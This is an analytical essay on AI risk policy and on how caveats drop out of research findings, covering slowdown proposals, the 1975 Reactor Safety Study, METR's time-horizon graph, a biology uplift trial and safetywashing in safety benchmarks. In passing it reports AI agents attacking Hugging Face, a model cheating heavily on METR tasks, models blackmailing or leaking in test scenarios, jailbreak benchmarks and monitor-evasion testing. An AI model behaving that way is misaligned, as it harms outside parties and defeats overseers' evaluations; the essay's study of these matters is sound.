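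The evidence that existential-risk claims drove military adoption is weaker. Task Force Lima may have chosen capability tests because AI researchers recommended them, because they were quick, or because nobody had a better method for such general systems. The paper does not distinguish between these explanations. It also describes Israel's use of AI to select targets in Gaza. The reports it cites raise grave questions about accuracy and civilian deaths, but the paper does not trace that use to fear of superintelligence.

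One of its quotations even counts against the claim that safety arguments have been used to support a race. Vice President JD Vance said in February 2025 that the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". Khlaaf and Myers West blame AI researchers for detaching the word "safety" from reliable engineering, which let a politician dismiss it. They may have done so, but Vance was rejecting safety as a reason for restraint, and he did not need a safety argument to urge people to win the race.

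The paper also groups together people who favour different policies. It cites an article by Hendrycks and Schmidt among its sources for the view that America should adopt AI quickly "above all else", although both men opposed a crash programme to build AGI. Some of what the paper calls speculative is also harder to dismiss since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and showed that an AI system can attack targets outside its task. The incident undermines the paper's scepticism about loss of control, but it equally supports the paper's concern about deploying insecure systems.

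Starr's division holds up against these objections, though the history is messier than Khlaaf and Myers West suggest. The Manhattan Project, where he began, was secret, so the public had no say in its risks. Starr also went beyond estimating risks when he recommended an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, which he took to match the everyday risks people normally accept. A recommendation still leaves the decision to others, provided they can see how he reached it. Numbers alone do not guarantee that they can, as the reception of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1970s assessment of American nuclear plants, later showed.

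### The same risks, the opposite policy

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement that shares many of the race argument's premises. They wrote that automated AI research could outrun people's ability to understand or control it, and that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. But they drew the opposite conclusion, that it should be made possible to slow down together, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for this.

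More than 1,200 people eventually signed, including Amodei and Pachocki, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The signers' views differed. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hoped the governance tools would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

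Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, pointed out that the signatories had asked for preparations, not for a change of pace now. Readers could easily miss how modest this request was. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported for CNN that they had urged the government to slow AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the general idea, and Altman said society might need time to "harden" against the new capabilities.

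That same month the AI Futures Project went further and recommended that the United States and China agree to a "verified slowdown", Axios reported. Companies would be open about everything except their model weights, the files that contain a trained model, so that outsiders could check what they were doing. This responds to Aschenbrenner's point about cheating, since a secret programme is tempting only while it can stay secret. The proposal still has to address whether inspectors could detect one.

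By September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for an actual slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the Hugging Face attack showed what misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet's infrastructure. He proposed first having independent evaluators work inside every leading company, then coordination among companies in democracies, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for the others.

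Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Critics of early pauses had long said that the time would be wasted. Amodei answers that the time has become more valuable, though he runs a company that benefited from not pausing earlier.

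Amodei has not given up the argument for a race between countries. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States, and wants restrictions on chips and better protection against model theft. He writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and Anthropic also argues that democracies "must lead" in AI. So he accepts much of Aschenbrenner's premise, but proposes to protect the lead mainly by holding China back, which leaves American companies room to slow down. China has an obvious reason to see this proposal as an attempt to win the race.

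### The governments' answer

According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, China responded by calling Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook", and the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. President Trump also refused to slow down, on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". His reason is the second premise of the race argument, without any mention of safety. Aschenbrenner had predicted that governments that understood the stakes would find it hard to cooperate, and in this case he was right.

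The refusal complicates Khlaaf and Myers West's use of Starr. They had accused technologists of deciding for everyone that the risks of speed were acceptable. But many technologists were now describing the risk and asking for help to reduce it, and an elected president turned them down. Formally, that is closer to Starr's division of roles. Still, one president's remark is not the broad public deliberation that Khlaaf and Myers West have in mind, and the companies could still choose to go more slowly than the government allows.

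Neither government ruled out all cooperation. Amodei welcomed a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and noted that a White House accord had encouraged steps similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators. He then proposed legislation, including speed limits to prevent fully automated self-improvement. A hotline and evaluators could make a later agreement easier to verify, but they don't limit the speed of AI development.

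## How do findings lose their caveats?

Starr wanted experts to estimate a risk and society to decide whether to accept it. That works only if the people deciding know how uncertain the estimate is. In 1975 American regulators published a study of nuclear accidents that left many readers far too confident, and a review group later worked out how. AI researchers have since had similar trouble with two graphs, one of computing power and one of the tasks that AI can do.

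### A reassuring number

The Atomic Energy Commission, which promoted nuclear power as well as regulating it, badly needed good news about accidents. Bartel (2016) explains why in *WASH-1400*, a history published by the commission's successor. A 1957 study had described the damage a worst-case accident could do, but nobody could say realistically how likely one was. Some experts refused to give any figure because doing so would encourage the belief that such a figure could exist. A 1965 update found even worse consequences because reactors had grown, and the commission did not publish it. When Senator Mike Gravel asked to see the update in 1970, the commission refused and promised a new study instead.

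The new study, led by Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took three years and cost about $4 million. His team started from possible faults, such as a burst pipe, and traced what would follow if each safety system worked or failed. They also worked backwards from the failure of a system to the smaller faults that could cause it.

Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance of the whole accident. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling fails one time in 100, both happen together once in 100,000 years, provided the failures are independent. If one earthquake or careless maintenance crew can cause both, the accident could be far more likely.

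The executive summary of the *Reactor Safety Study*, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in October 1975, compared possible accidents at 100 nuclear plants with dangers Americans already lived with.

| Cause of death | Chance per person per year |
|---|---|
| Motor vehicles | 1 in 4,000 |
| Air travel | 1 in 100,000 |
| Lightning | 1 in 2,000,000 |
| Accidents at 100 nuclear plants | 1 in 5,000,000,000 |

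The team also estimated that non-nuclear events were about 10,000 times more likely than nuclear plants to kill large numbers of people.

The summary did contain caveats. The team explained in a footnote that it had compared only deaths soon after an accident, because it had no matching data on the slower effects of other disasters. It discussed later cancers separately. Notes under the graphs gave the uncertainty in the nuclear probabilities as a factor of five in either direction. The team also declined to judge whether the risk was acceptable and wanted "a broader segment of society" to decide, a division of roles very close to Starr's.

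The NRC's press officers were less careful. Hendrie (1979), a policy statement that NRC chairman Joseph Hendrie later sent to Congress, quotes their press release at length. They wrote that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely "to produce fatal accidents" than other human activities, but left out that the team had made this comparison for accidents that kill large numbers of people. In the quoted passages, they also gave the one-in-five-billion figure without a range.

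Officials started simplifying the findings before the final report came out. In 1974 Dixy Lee Ray, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, told Congress that a major accident was about as likely as drawing four of a kind at poker twice. Critics objected that the odds in poker are known far better than the odds of a meltdown.

While several states were considering moratoria on nuclear plants, even the study's main investigator wrote an article for general readers, *Nuclear power*, subtitled "safe by any measure". He pointed to several thousand reactor-years of operation without a plant accident killing or injuring any member of the public. But the study's summary gave only about 200 reactor-years for commercial plants of the type it examined, so most of his total must have come from other reactors.

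### What the reviewers found

In 1977 Representative Morris Udall told the NRC that many people thought the study gave "a misleading impression of the certainty and comprehensiveness of its conclusions". He asked for an independent group to write a new summary. The NRC instead appointed seven experts, including past critics and defenders of the study, to review the technical work.

Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the study a conscientious and honest effort and judged its method sound, but they could not tell whether its probability for a core melt was too high or too low. Rasmussen's team had exaggerated the danger in some places, for instance by not counting operators' ability to improvise during an accident, and had probably understated it in others, notably where one cause could disable several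 systems. The reviewers were also not convinced that fires and earthquakes added as little risk as the team had concluded. They were certain that the error margins were too narrow, but could not say by how much.

The range that journalists left out was itself too narrow, so even a reader who copied every caveat faithfully would have ended up overconfident. If the range had been right, leaving it out would have misled readers very little. Even if the probability of nuclear accidents had been five times the team's estimate, other events would still have been about 2,000 times more likely to kill large numbers of people.

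Lewis and his colleagues were most critical of the executive summary, which the public and policymakers read far more than the rest. They found that it did not adequately convey the consequences of an accident or the uncertainty in the probabilities, and had therefore "lent itself to misuse". Much of the uncertainty had thus been lost before any journalist or politician saw the findings. Some people had used the study to judge whether reactor risks were acceptable, which the study's team had expressly avoided doing. Lewis told the NRC that the executive summary was not really a summary. He thought it had been written to tell the public that reactors were safe compared with other risks, and should never have been attached to the report.

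Outside experts might have caught this earlier, but the main report was so hard to follow that they struggled to trace a calculation through it. They also had to compete for attention with many commenters who had no technical expertise. Lewis and his colleagues thought part of the NRC's staff had developed a "siege mentality" and no longer distinguished reasonable attacks from unreasonable ones.

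### Taking it back

In January 1979 the NRC withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement of the Executive Summary" and stopped treating the study's estimate of the overall risk as reliable. It told its staff to send the Lewis report and the new policy statement to every known recipient of the study, and to attach both to any copy they sent out afterwards. Staff who used the study's overall results to compare nuclear power with other risks had to show how wide the uncertainty was.

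The NRC still let staff use the study's numbers to compare alternative reactor designs, as long as they took the criticisms into account. This makes sense because an error that doubles the estimated risk of both designs does not change which one looks safer, though it can change whether either looks safe enough.

The NRC's withdrawal of support also lost its caveats in press coverage. The NRC had disowned the study's summary and overall risk figure, but in the same statement it supported wider use of the study's method. Two days later, in headlines that Bartel quotes, The Washington Post reported that the NRC had called the 1975 report unreliable, and The New York Times reported that it had revoked support for the study. Anyone who read only the headlines could easily have concluded that the whole study was worthless.

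Two months later, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a small loss of coolant that its operators misunderstood. Rasmussen's team had identified small coolant leaks and human error as important sources of risk, and Lewis's group had complained that the NRC's priorities did not adequately reflect this. A history published by the American Nuclear Society credits the study with identifying key weaknesses that led to the accident, and the study's reputation recovered. For years, people had argued about its estimate of total risk, which was its least reliable part, and had given less attention to its more useful ranking of accidents.

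The NRC also asked its staff how far past decisions had depended on the study. In a survey that the NRC (2020) has since released, staff concluded that people had referred to the study too often but had seldom used it in licensing. The staff had an interest in saying it was seldom used, because relying on a discredited number would have called their earlier decisions into question.

### One trend, three conclusions

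In 2018 OpenAI published "AI and Compute", which found that the computing power used by the largest machine learning projects was doubling about every three months. OpenAI presented this as a reason to prepare for "systems far outside today's capabilities". Its chief technology officer, Greg Brockman, used the same trend to argue that AGI might be near.

In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, Garfinkel pointed out that the data could just as easily support the opposite conclusion. Suppose people believed that a decade of progress had taken ten times more computing power, then learned that it had taken a hundred times more. Each tenfold increase would have produced only half as much progress as they had thought. Such fast growth in computing power is also harder to sustain. On this reading, progress should soon slow down, and AI will then be less impressive than people had hoped.

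Garfinkel considered this more or less the default reading, because researchers in other fields, such as drug discovery, usually treat rapidly rising spending as a bad sign for future progress. He allowed that AI might be different. If someone could estimate how much computing power it takes to match the human brain, show that developers will reach that level before growth runs out, and argue that little else is needed, the trend might shorten a forecast from ten years to five. But he found it very hard to make all three steps convincing, and the trend supported at most the second. He added that OpenAI had measured only the best-funded projects, which is of little use if progress depends on what a typical talented researcher can afford.

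Judging by OpenAI's huge compute deals of 2025, money has been less of an obstacle than he suggested, but his point about the argument's logic still holds. OpenAI had measured how much computing power went in, and readers had to assume how much capability would come out. The graph had no caveat to remove, and readers who made different assumptions could quote it accurately and still reach opposite conclusions.

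### How METR makes its number

METR's time-horizon graph, first published in 2025, measures capability more directly. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, though it estimates the time for some of them. It then has the model try the same tasks and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer.

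The original set had about 170 tasks, mostly in software and AI research. Sixty-six took a person between one and 30 seconds, 97 took between about a minute and 30 hours, and seven took at least eight hours. In simplified form, the curve gives the chance that a model succeeds at a task that takes a person *t* hours as

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *h* is the time horizon and *b* controls how steeply success falls. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. Suppose *h* is four hours and *b* is 1. The model then succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks, so someone who wants 80% reliability should think of it as a one-hour model.

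METR's 80% horizon is not an independent measurement, because it comes from a fitted curve with only two adjustable numbers. If a new model does better than an earlier one on the hardest tasks and no worse on the rest, its curve can be flatter, which may lower its 80% horizon.

### What the number leaves out

In January 2026 METR published a note in which one of the graph's main authors described the graph's limitations. The author still believed in the core results but thought many people overstated their precision and drew conclusions that the evidence did not fully support.

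A four-hour horizon means that a model has a 50% chance of completing a task that would take a person four hours. The model usually finishes much faster than a person would, so the figure doesn't show how long it can work alone. It also doesn't mean that an employer can hand over every task shorter than four hours, because some work is worth automating only if it succeeds at least 98% of the time, particularly when mistakes are costly or hard to spot.

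The estimates are also rough. For Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The author did not know whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Measuring 99% reliability would take about 300 very varied tasks at each length, more than the whole original set.

The horizon also depends heavily on the kind of work. In a follow-up study, METR found similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen, partly because models see poorly. By one estimate, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. All the tasks in METR's main set are self-contained, while most projects that take people months involve working with others, so it is unclear what a horizon of several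 months would mean.

METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how it treated cheating. The model cheated so often in the June 2026 test that METR gave three estimates: 11.3 hours under the strictest treatment, 71 hours, and more than 270 hours under the most lenient. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, a gap that corresponds to more than two and a half years of progress at METR's long-run rate of one doubling every seven months. Somebody could quote the highest figure to impress investors or the lowest to reassure the public. Either figure would be correctly cited, but without METR's warning that none of the estimates was robust.

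The January note expressed more confidence in the long-run trend than in any model's score. The horizon had doubled every six to seven months, and a straight extrapolation reached one working month (167 hours) in 2030. Assuming a curve instead is risky because the forecast can change greatly with how quickly growth is assumed to speed up. In a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, varying that assumption puts the first AI able to automate coding anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

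### How the wording changes

Some of the loose wording came from METR itself. On its website, it proposed measuring AI by "the length of tasks AI agents can complete", which omits the 50% success rate. It also predicted agents that "can independently complete a large fraction of software tasks" that take people days or weeks. The prediction does specify software, but the word "independently" could lead readers to think the horizon is how long a model can work alone, a misreading METR later had to correct.

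The summary of *The most important graph in AI right now*, a podcast interview with METR's founder, Beth Barnes, opens with the claim that models have an even chance of completing a task that would take an expert an hour. This opening keeps the success rate and the comparison with human time, but it gives no error margin and does not limit the claim to software, so a reader might think it applies to an hour of a lawyer's or a plumber's work.

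Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, noted that METR's paper did not claim to cover tasks in general, but that people who shared it on social media treated it as if it did. None of the posts he had seen considered that a graph about software might not apply to other kinds of thinking.

Warnings about misreading METR's best-known graph can also misdescribe it. AInauten's *This is the most misunderstood graph in AI* complains that nobody reads the footnotes, then describes the graph as a bar chart of how many hacking and self-replication tasks a model can solve. The graph actually plots task length over time. By contrast, the journalist Derek Thompson talked to METR employees and read their explanations before listing the main misunderstandings.

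In February 2026 Thomas Kwa, one of the METR researchers behind the graph, told MIT Technology Review that the hype machine would strip out the caveats whatever METR did. He may be right about social media, but METR can control its own headline, and a headline that includes "software tasks" and "half the time" is harder to misquote than one that leaves both for the body of the paper.

### Is the graph worth keeping?

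Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, that the problem is much larger than careless reading. He thinks the graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers.

Witkin's first objection is that the tasks are unrealistic. They can all be scored automatically, a single mistake is rarely serious, and none involves dealing with other people or AI agents. METR had rated its tasks for "messiness", or how closely they resembled difficult real work. In the original results, no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half, and Witkin thinks this arguably should have been the headline. The 30% figure is out of date, because models' time horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the paper, but the gap between tidy and messy tasks is still a good reason for caution.

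He also suspects that some models had seen the answers. METR drew most of its tasks from a larger collection, and about a third of the tasks in that collection have public solutions. By his count, almost two thirds of the tasks METR used may be contaminated in some way.

Witkin's best evidence concerns how long people took to complete the tasks. For the 97 medium and long tasks, METR used 286 successful attempts, about three per task. It recruited people mainly through its own staff's contacts and paid them by the hour, with bonuses for success and for finishing fastest, but Witkin argues that most still had reason to go slowly. On the shorter tasks, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. On some problems from METR's own software, its engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than the people it had hired. A model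 that matches five hours of an outsider's work may therefore match only one hour of an expert's.

METR's note mentions some choices that instead make its horizon estimates too low. METR left out failed attempts, although a person who gives up after six hours is evidence that the task takes longer than that. It also averaged times in a way that gives figures about a fifth lower than an ordinary mean would. Correcting for these choices would change the estimates by much less than a factor of 5, though, and Witkin is probably right that the absolute horizons overstate what models can do compared with an experienced employee.

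Witkin is less convincing about the trend. If METR had overstated every human time by the same factor, correcting the error would shrink every horizon by that factor but leave the doubling time unchanged. Witkin replies that the error may be larger for long tasks, where expertise saves more time, which would make real progress slower than it looks. For a rough estimate of the effect, suppose a task's true length is proportional to its measured length to the power 0.8. METR's tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length, so the longest would be overstated about six times as much as the shortest (10,000^0.2 ≈ 6.3). The doubling time would rise from 7 months to just under 9 (7/0.8), so growth would still be rapid even with a large error of this kind.

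The claim that progress has recently accelerated is harder to defend. METR's longest tasks determine the newest models' scores, but for most of those tasks, the time a human would need is only an estimate. METR concedes in its note that errors in these estimates could distort the apparent speedup in 2025. Witkin also points out that METR's confidence intervals are too narrow because they reflect the choice of tasks but not the uncertainty in the human times. Lewis's group had found the same fault in the reactor study.

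Witkin concludes that the graph "cannot be saved" and that people should look for better information. One reader replied that the graph clearly contains some signal, and that critics could help more by predicting exactly where the trend will fail. For example, a critic who thinks METR's recruits were slow could predict how much faster another group would be, which somebody could then test. That seems better than discarding the graph, since people will estimate how fast AI is improving with or without it.

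### When a weak result becomes an all-clear

Readers can also lose the caveats on a reassuring result. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial with 153 participants that tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory biology, a concern for people who fear engineered pathogens. On the main outcome, 5.2% of participants with AI help succeeded, compared with 6.6% without it, and the difference was not statistically significant. But when they pooled results across tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a wide margin of error that included no benefit.

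The first result is too imprecise to prove that AI does not help, though it could easily be quoted as proof. The two groups were nearly equal in size, and the percentages correspond to about four successes in the AI group and five in the other, so one more success in the AI group would have made their success rates almost equal. By a rough calculation, the data are consistent with anything from AI help lowering the success rate by nine percentage points to raising it by six, which would nearly double it. If AI doubled the rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would fail to detect the increase about seven times in ten.

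The two results are compatible. If a job needs two steps that succeed independently, and AI makes each step 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the whole job becomes about twice as likely to succeed (1.4 × 1.4 ≈ 2). This trial could easily have missed an effect of that size.

The 1.4 does not prove that AI is dangerous either. The researchers calculated this estimate after the main comparison had detected no effect, and the true effect could be zero. Even a definite gain in the laboratory would not show how much more likely an attack had become, because an attacker also needs a motive, materials and other skills. Developers can still quote the 5.2% to argue for releasing a model, and campaigners can quote the 1.4 to argue against it. Both figures describe models from mid-2025, so neither shows what a novice could do with a model released since then.

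## How can safety claims mislead funders?

A foundation, government or investor that wants to make AI safer must often choose between projects it cannot judge for itself. Much of what it knows about a project comes from the people who want the money. They may be honest and still give the wrong impression, because the same work can make AI both safer and more capable. For example, the neural probes Eth argued for would also help advance the kind of AI he considered most dangerous.

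Safetywashing means presenting gains in general capability as gains in safety, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. People often use the term when arguing about AI companies, but the best-known attempt to measure the problem was a study of benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to show progress.

### Ranking models by ability and by safety

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether models that do well on safety benchmarks are simply the more capable ones. They first needed a single number for each model's general ability. They took the results of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and common sense, and rescaled each test so that the average was 0 and the spread was the same. They then calculated

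capability score = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*₁₂,

where each *z* is a model's rescaled result on one test and the weights *w* are those that spread the models out as much as possible, given a fixed overall size for the weights. Statisticians call this combination the first principal component. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, so this one number captured 70.8% of the variation in the results.

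Next, they ranked the models by capability score and by their result on each safety benchmark, reversing some safety scores so that higher always meant safer. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between the capability ranking and each safety ranking. It is 100% if the order is the same, 0% if the rankings are unrelated and −100% if one is the reverse of the other.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
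|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Which of two answers people prefer | 62.1% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues found that about half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked general capability. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and Ren and colleagues treated any correlation below 40% as low. Researchers had used MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena to measure alignment with human preferences, but people prefer clever assistants, so a developer can raise its scores on both by training a larger model.

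The low figure for CrowS-Pairs suggests that capability alone does not give a model a good score on that test. More capable models did worse on the sycophancy test. The WMDP result is less surprising, because a weak model gets a good safety score if it simply lacks the knowledge being tested.

The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of test. If a model is well calibrated, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right, which helps people decide when to trust it. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between a model's stated confidence and the outcome (1 if it was right, 0 if it was wrong), so lower is better. A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.24. A model that is always 99% confident but right only 95% of the time is overconfident, yet its score is about 0.05 because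 it is more accurate.

Ren and colleagues found this effect in real chat models. Performance on the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure that isolates calibration. An applicant could report the Brier score as evidence of better calibration without saying anything false, and a funder who did not know the formula would probably not object.

Ren and colleagues name grant applications as one of three sources of safetywashing, because researchers have a reason to describe their work as safety research when applying to a grantmaker that wants to fund it. The other two are corporate publicity and the habit of counting anything from a well-known safety team as safety research. This account of incentives is plausible, but they do not document a grant that went to mislabelled work.

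### What a correlation can tell a funder

A benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with general capabilities. If more capable models repeat fewer misconceptions, they are better in that respect. But Ren and colleagues argue that the problem will probably shrink as developers build more capable models, so safety researchers may do more good elsewhere. This gives funders good reason to doubt that a grant to work on it would add much, though a property that improved with scale up to 2024 may not keep improving.

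A correlation across models also doesn't determine what a particular technique achieves. Suppose models at one level of ability usually score 60 on a truthfulness test, and models at the next level usually score 70. A team that moves to the higher level and scores 70 has only followed the trend. If it scores 80, or gets from 60 to 70 without making its model more capable, it has probably found something useful. Ren and colleagues accept that researchers can compare techniques on the same model, but they think this rule is weak because developers are under pressure to improve the score by any means once a benchmark becomes popular.

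A low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good, because scores that depended only on chance would also have a correlation near zero.

Some of their interpretation is stronger than the data justify. A correlation of 62.1% means that the capability ranking accounts for only about 39% of the variation in the Chatbot Arena ranking (0.621² ≈ 0.39), so much of what people voted for was something other than capability. The sample of 26 models was also small. By a rough calculation that treats the models as unrelated, an observed correlation of 62% is compatible with a true one anywhere from about 30% to 82%. For CrowS-Pairs, the range is about −13% to 61%, which overlaps with the first. Many of the models come from the same families, so the true uncertainty is larger. The correlations above 80% are much more secure.

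All the models date from 2024 or earlier and answered questions as chatbots. A correlation among them is weak evidence about the agents of 2026, which are trained with far more reinforcement learning and can act on the outside world.

### Newer tests of the tests

In the closest follow-up, *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. They found that the link between safety scores and capability depended heavily on the scoring rule, even within one benchmark.

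In R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. F1 correlated at 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but the share of safe records that models labelled correctly correlated with MMLU at only 0.16. An applicant could therefore give a funder the impression that R-Judge mostly measures capability, or that it hardly does, by choosing which result to report.

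The main score also has a basic flaw. In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that labels everything unsafe without reading it catches all of them, and 52.7% of its labels are correct. Its F1 is

2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) ≈ 0.69,

which beat five of the 21 models with usable results, even though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree.

An applicant who tests only a handful of models can easily find an impressive pattern by chance, as Wang and colleagues' early findings show. The figure of 0.16 was 0.85 when they had tested only their first nine models. With seven models, those better at recognising safe records seemed more willing to carry out harmful tasks themselves (a correlation of −0.64), but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

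*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) is a broader study, covering 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. Benchmarks presented as measuring the same aspect of safety often ranked the models quite differently. A funder who asks for "a bias test", for example, therefore leaves the applicant free to choose a favourable one, even if the rankings differ only because the benchmarks' designers had different reasonable ideas of bias.

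Desai and colleagues also confirmed a suspicion in *Safetywashing*, that accuracy on the bias test BBQ reflects capability more than bias. BBQ asks about social groups, and some of its questions contain enough information to give a definite answer. In 2024, accuracy on those questions had a 76.8% correlation with capability. BBQ's designers had presented them as a contrast to the ambiguous questions that reveal bias, and Ren and colleagues criticized Google DeepMind for reporting them as a safety result anyway. Desai and colleagues found that a model's rank on BBQ accuracy agreed more closely with its rank on reasoning tests than with its rank on other bias tests. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new commercial model.

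A benchmark that does not track capability can have other faults. Scores on Ren and colleagues' jailbreak tests, which use tricks to get past a model's safeguards, correlated negatively with capability, at between about -28% and -43%. The tests drew on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. According to *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), a single underlying tendency to refuse such requests does not explain how models respond to HarmBench. The total HarmBench score can still be good enough for ranking overall safety, but an applicant who claims to have strengthened one particular tendency needs more specific evidence.

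Two surveys suggest that these weaknesses are common. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reports that 68% of safety benchmarks rely on isolated, single-turn exchanges. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites an earlier review of AI benchmarks, in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Newer evidence also supports the claim that capability can make safety worse. Wang and colleagues found that models with more knowledge were more likely to blackmail someone or leak information in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and avoiding this behaviour. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) lists several other benchmarks whose designers found more capable models easier to attack or more prone to misbehave. Nobody independently checked those reports for the survey, but they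 come from quite different kinds of test.

### Which safety work companies pay for anyway

Even genuine safety work may not need outside money. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They sorted the papers into nine approaches and listed two more on which the companies had published nothing.

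| Approach | Papers |
|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 |
| Looking inside models for readable concepts | 19 |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 |
| Honest AI | 3 |
| Safety by design | 2 |
| Unlearning dangerous abilities | 2 |
| Deliberately building small examples of misaligned AI | 1 |
| Safety among several interacting AI systems | 0 |
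| Controlling AI that may be misaligned | 0 |

Companies have an incentive to do safety research if it protects their reputation, helps them comply with regulation or makes their products more useful. Training on human ratings began as a safety technique, but it also makes chatbots more helpful and less likely to embarrass their makers. Nearly two fifths of the papers are in this area, which overlaps with the area where Ren and colleagues found safety hard to separate from capability.

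A grant application can be accurate in every detail and still mislead a funder about how much safety research the grant will add. Suppose a foundation gives a company $1 million for work that the company had an 80% chance of funding anyway. On average, the grant adds only $200,000 of safety research and frees $800,000 of the company's money for something else, which may well be a larger model.

Delaney and colleagues picked out three approaches with few or no papers: small examples of misaligned AI, interactions between AI systems, and safety by design. They did not expect companies' incentives to work on these to grow much, and they thought progress might be slow without support from governments, philanthropists or academics. But they did not judge whether the approaches would work, and they warned that their analysis could not identify good grants on its own. Companies may neglect an approach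 because it earns them nothing, or because their researchers have looked at it and doubt it will work.

The counts also leave out some safety research that companies keep secret, and they don't reflect spending, since a paper can cost very little or many millions of dollars in computing. The zero for controlling misaligned AI is surely out of date, because in 2026 OpenAI was testing whether Astra could get past its internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

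### Public money for safer architectures

Some people want governments to intervene in safety by design, the subject of two papers out of 80. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a secure international institution that would be the only one in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would ban all other training runs above a set amount of computing power. The institution's researchers would develop "safer architectures" to replace today's black-box models, an explicit use of differential technological development.

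The consortium would first try to build provably safe systems that match the abilities of existing models. It would make them more capable only if it succeeded; otherwise it would stop and wait for a breakthrough.

Hausenloy and colleagues concede that people "currently lack substantial empirical evidence" for safer architectures and say only that such systems seem possible in theory. One of their examples is a system that imitates human reasoning closely enough for its limits to be predictable. They add that their examples could not compete with black-box systems that use more computing power. This is partly why they want the ban, and it would also make private investors unlikely to pay for the research.

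The acknowledgement of how little evidence there is for the designs appears in a passage on limitations. A minister who read only the abstract would learn that the consortium could significantly reduce the chance of misaligned or runaway AI, but would miss this caveat. However, much of that reduction would come from the ban, which does not require the new architectures to work.

The research could also backfire. The consortium might look for ways to get the same abilities from a smaller black box, and Hausenloy and colleagues warn that applying those methods to the largest models could make them much more powerful. They therefore want the consortium to vet its results before sharing them, even with researchers in member states. The risk of backfiring also weakened Christiano's case for agents.

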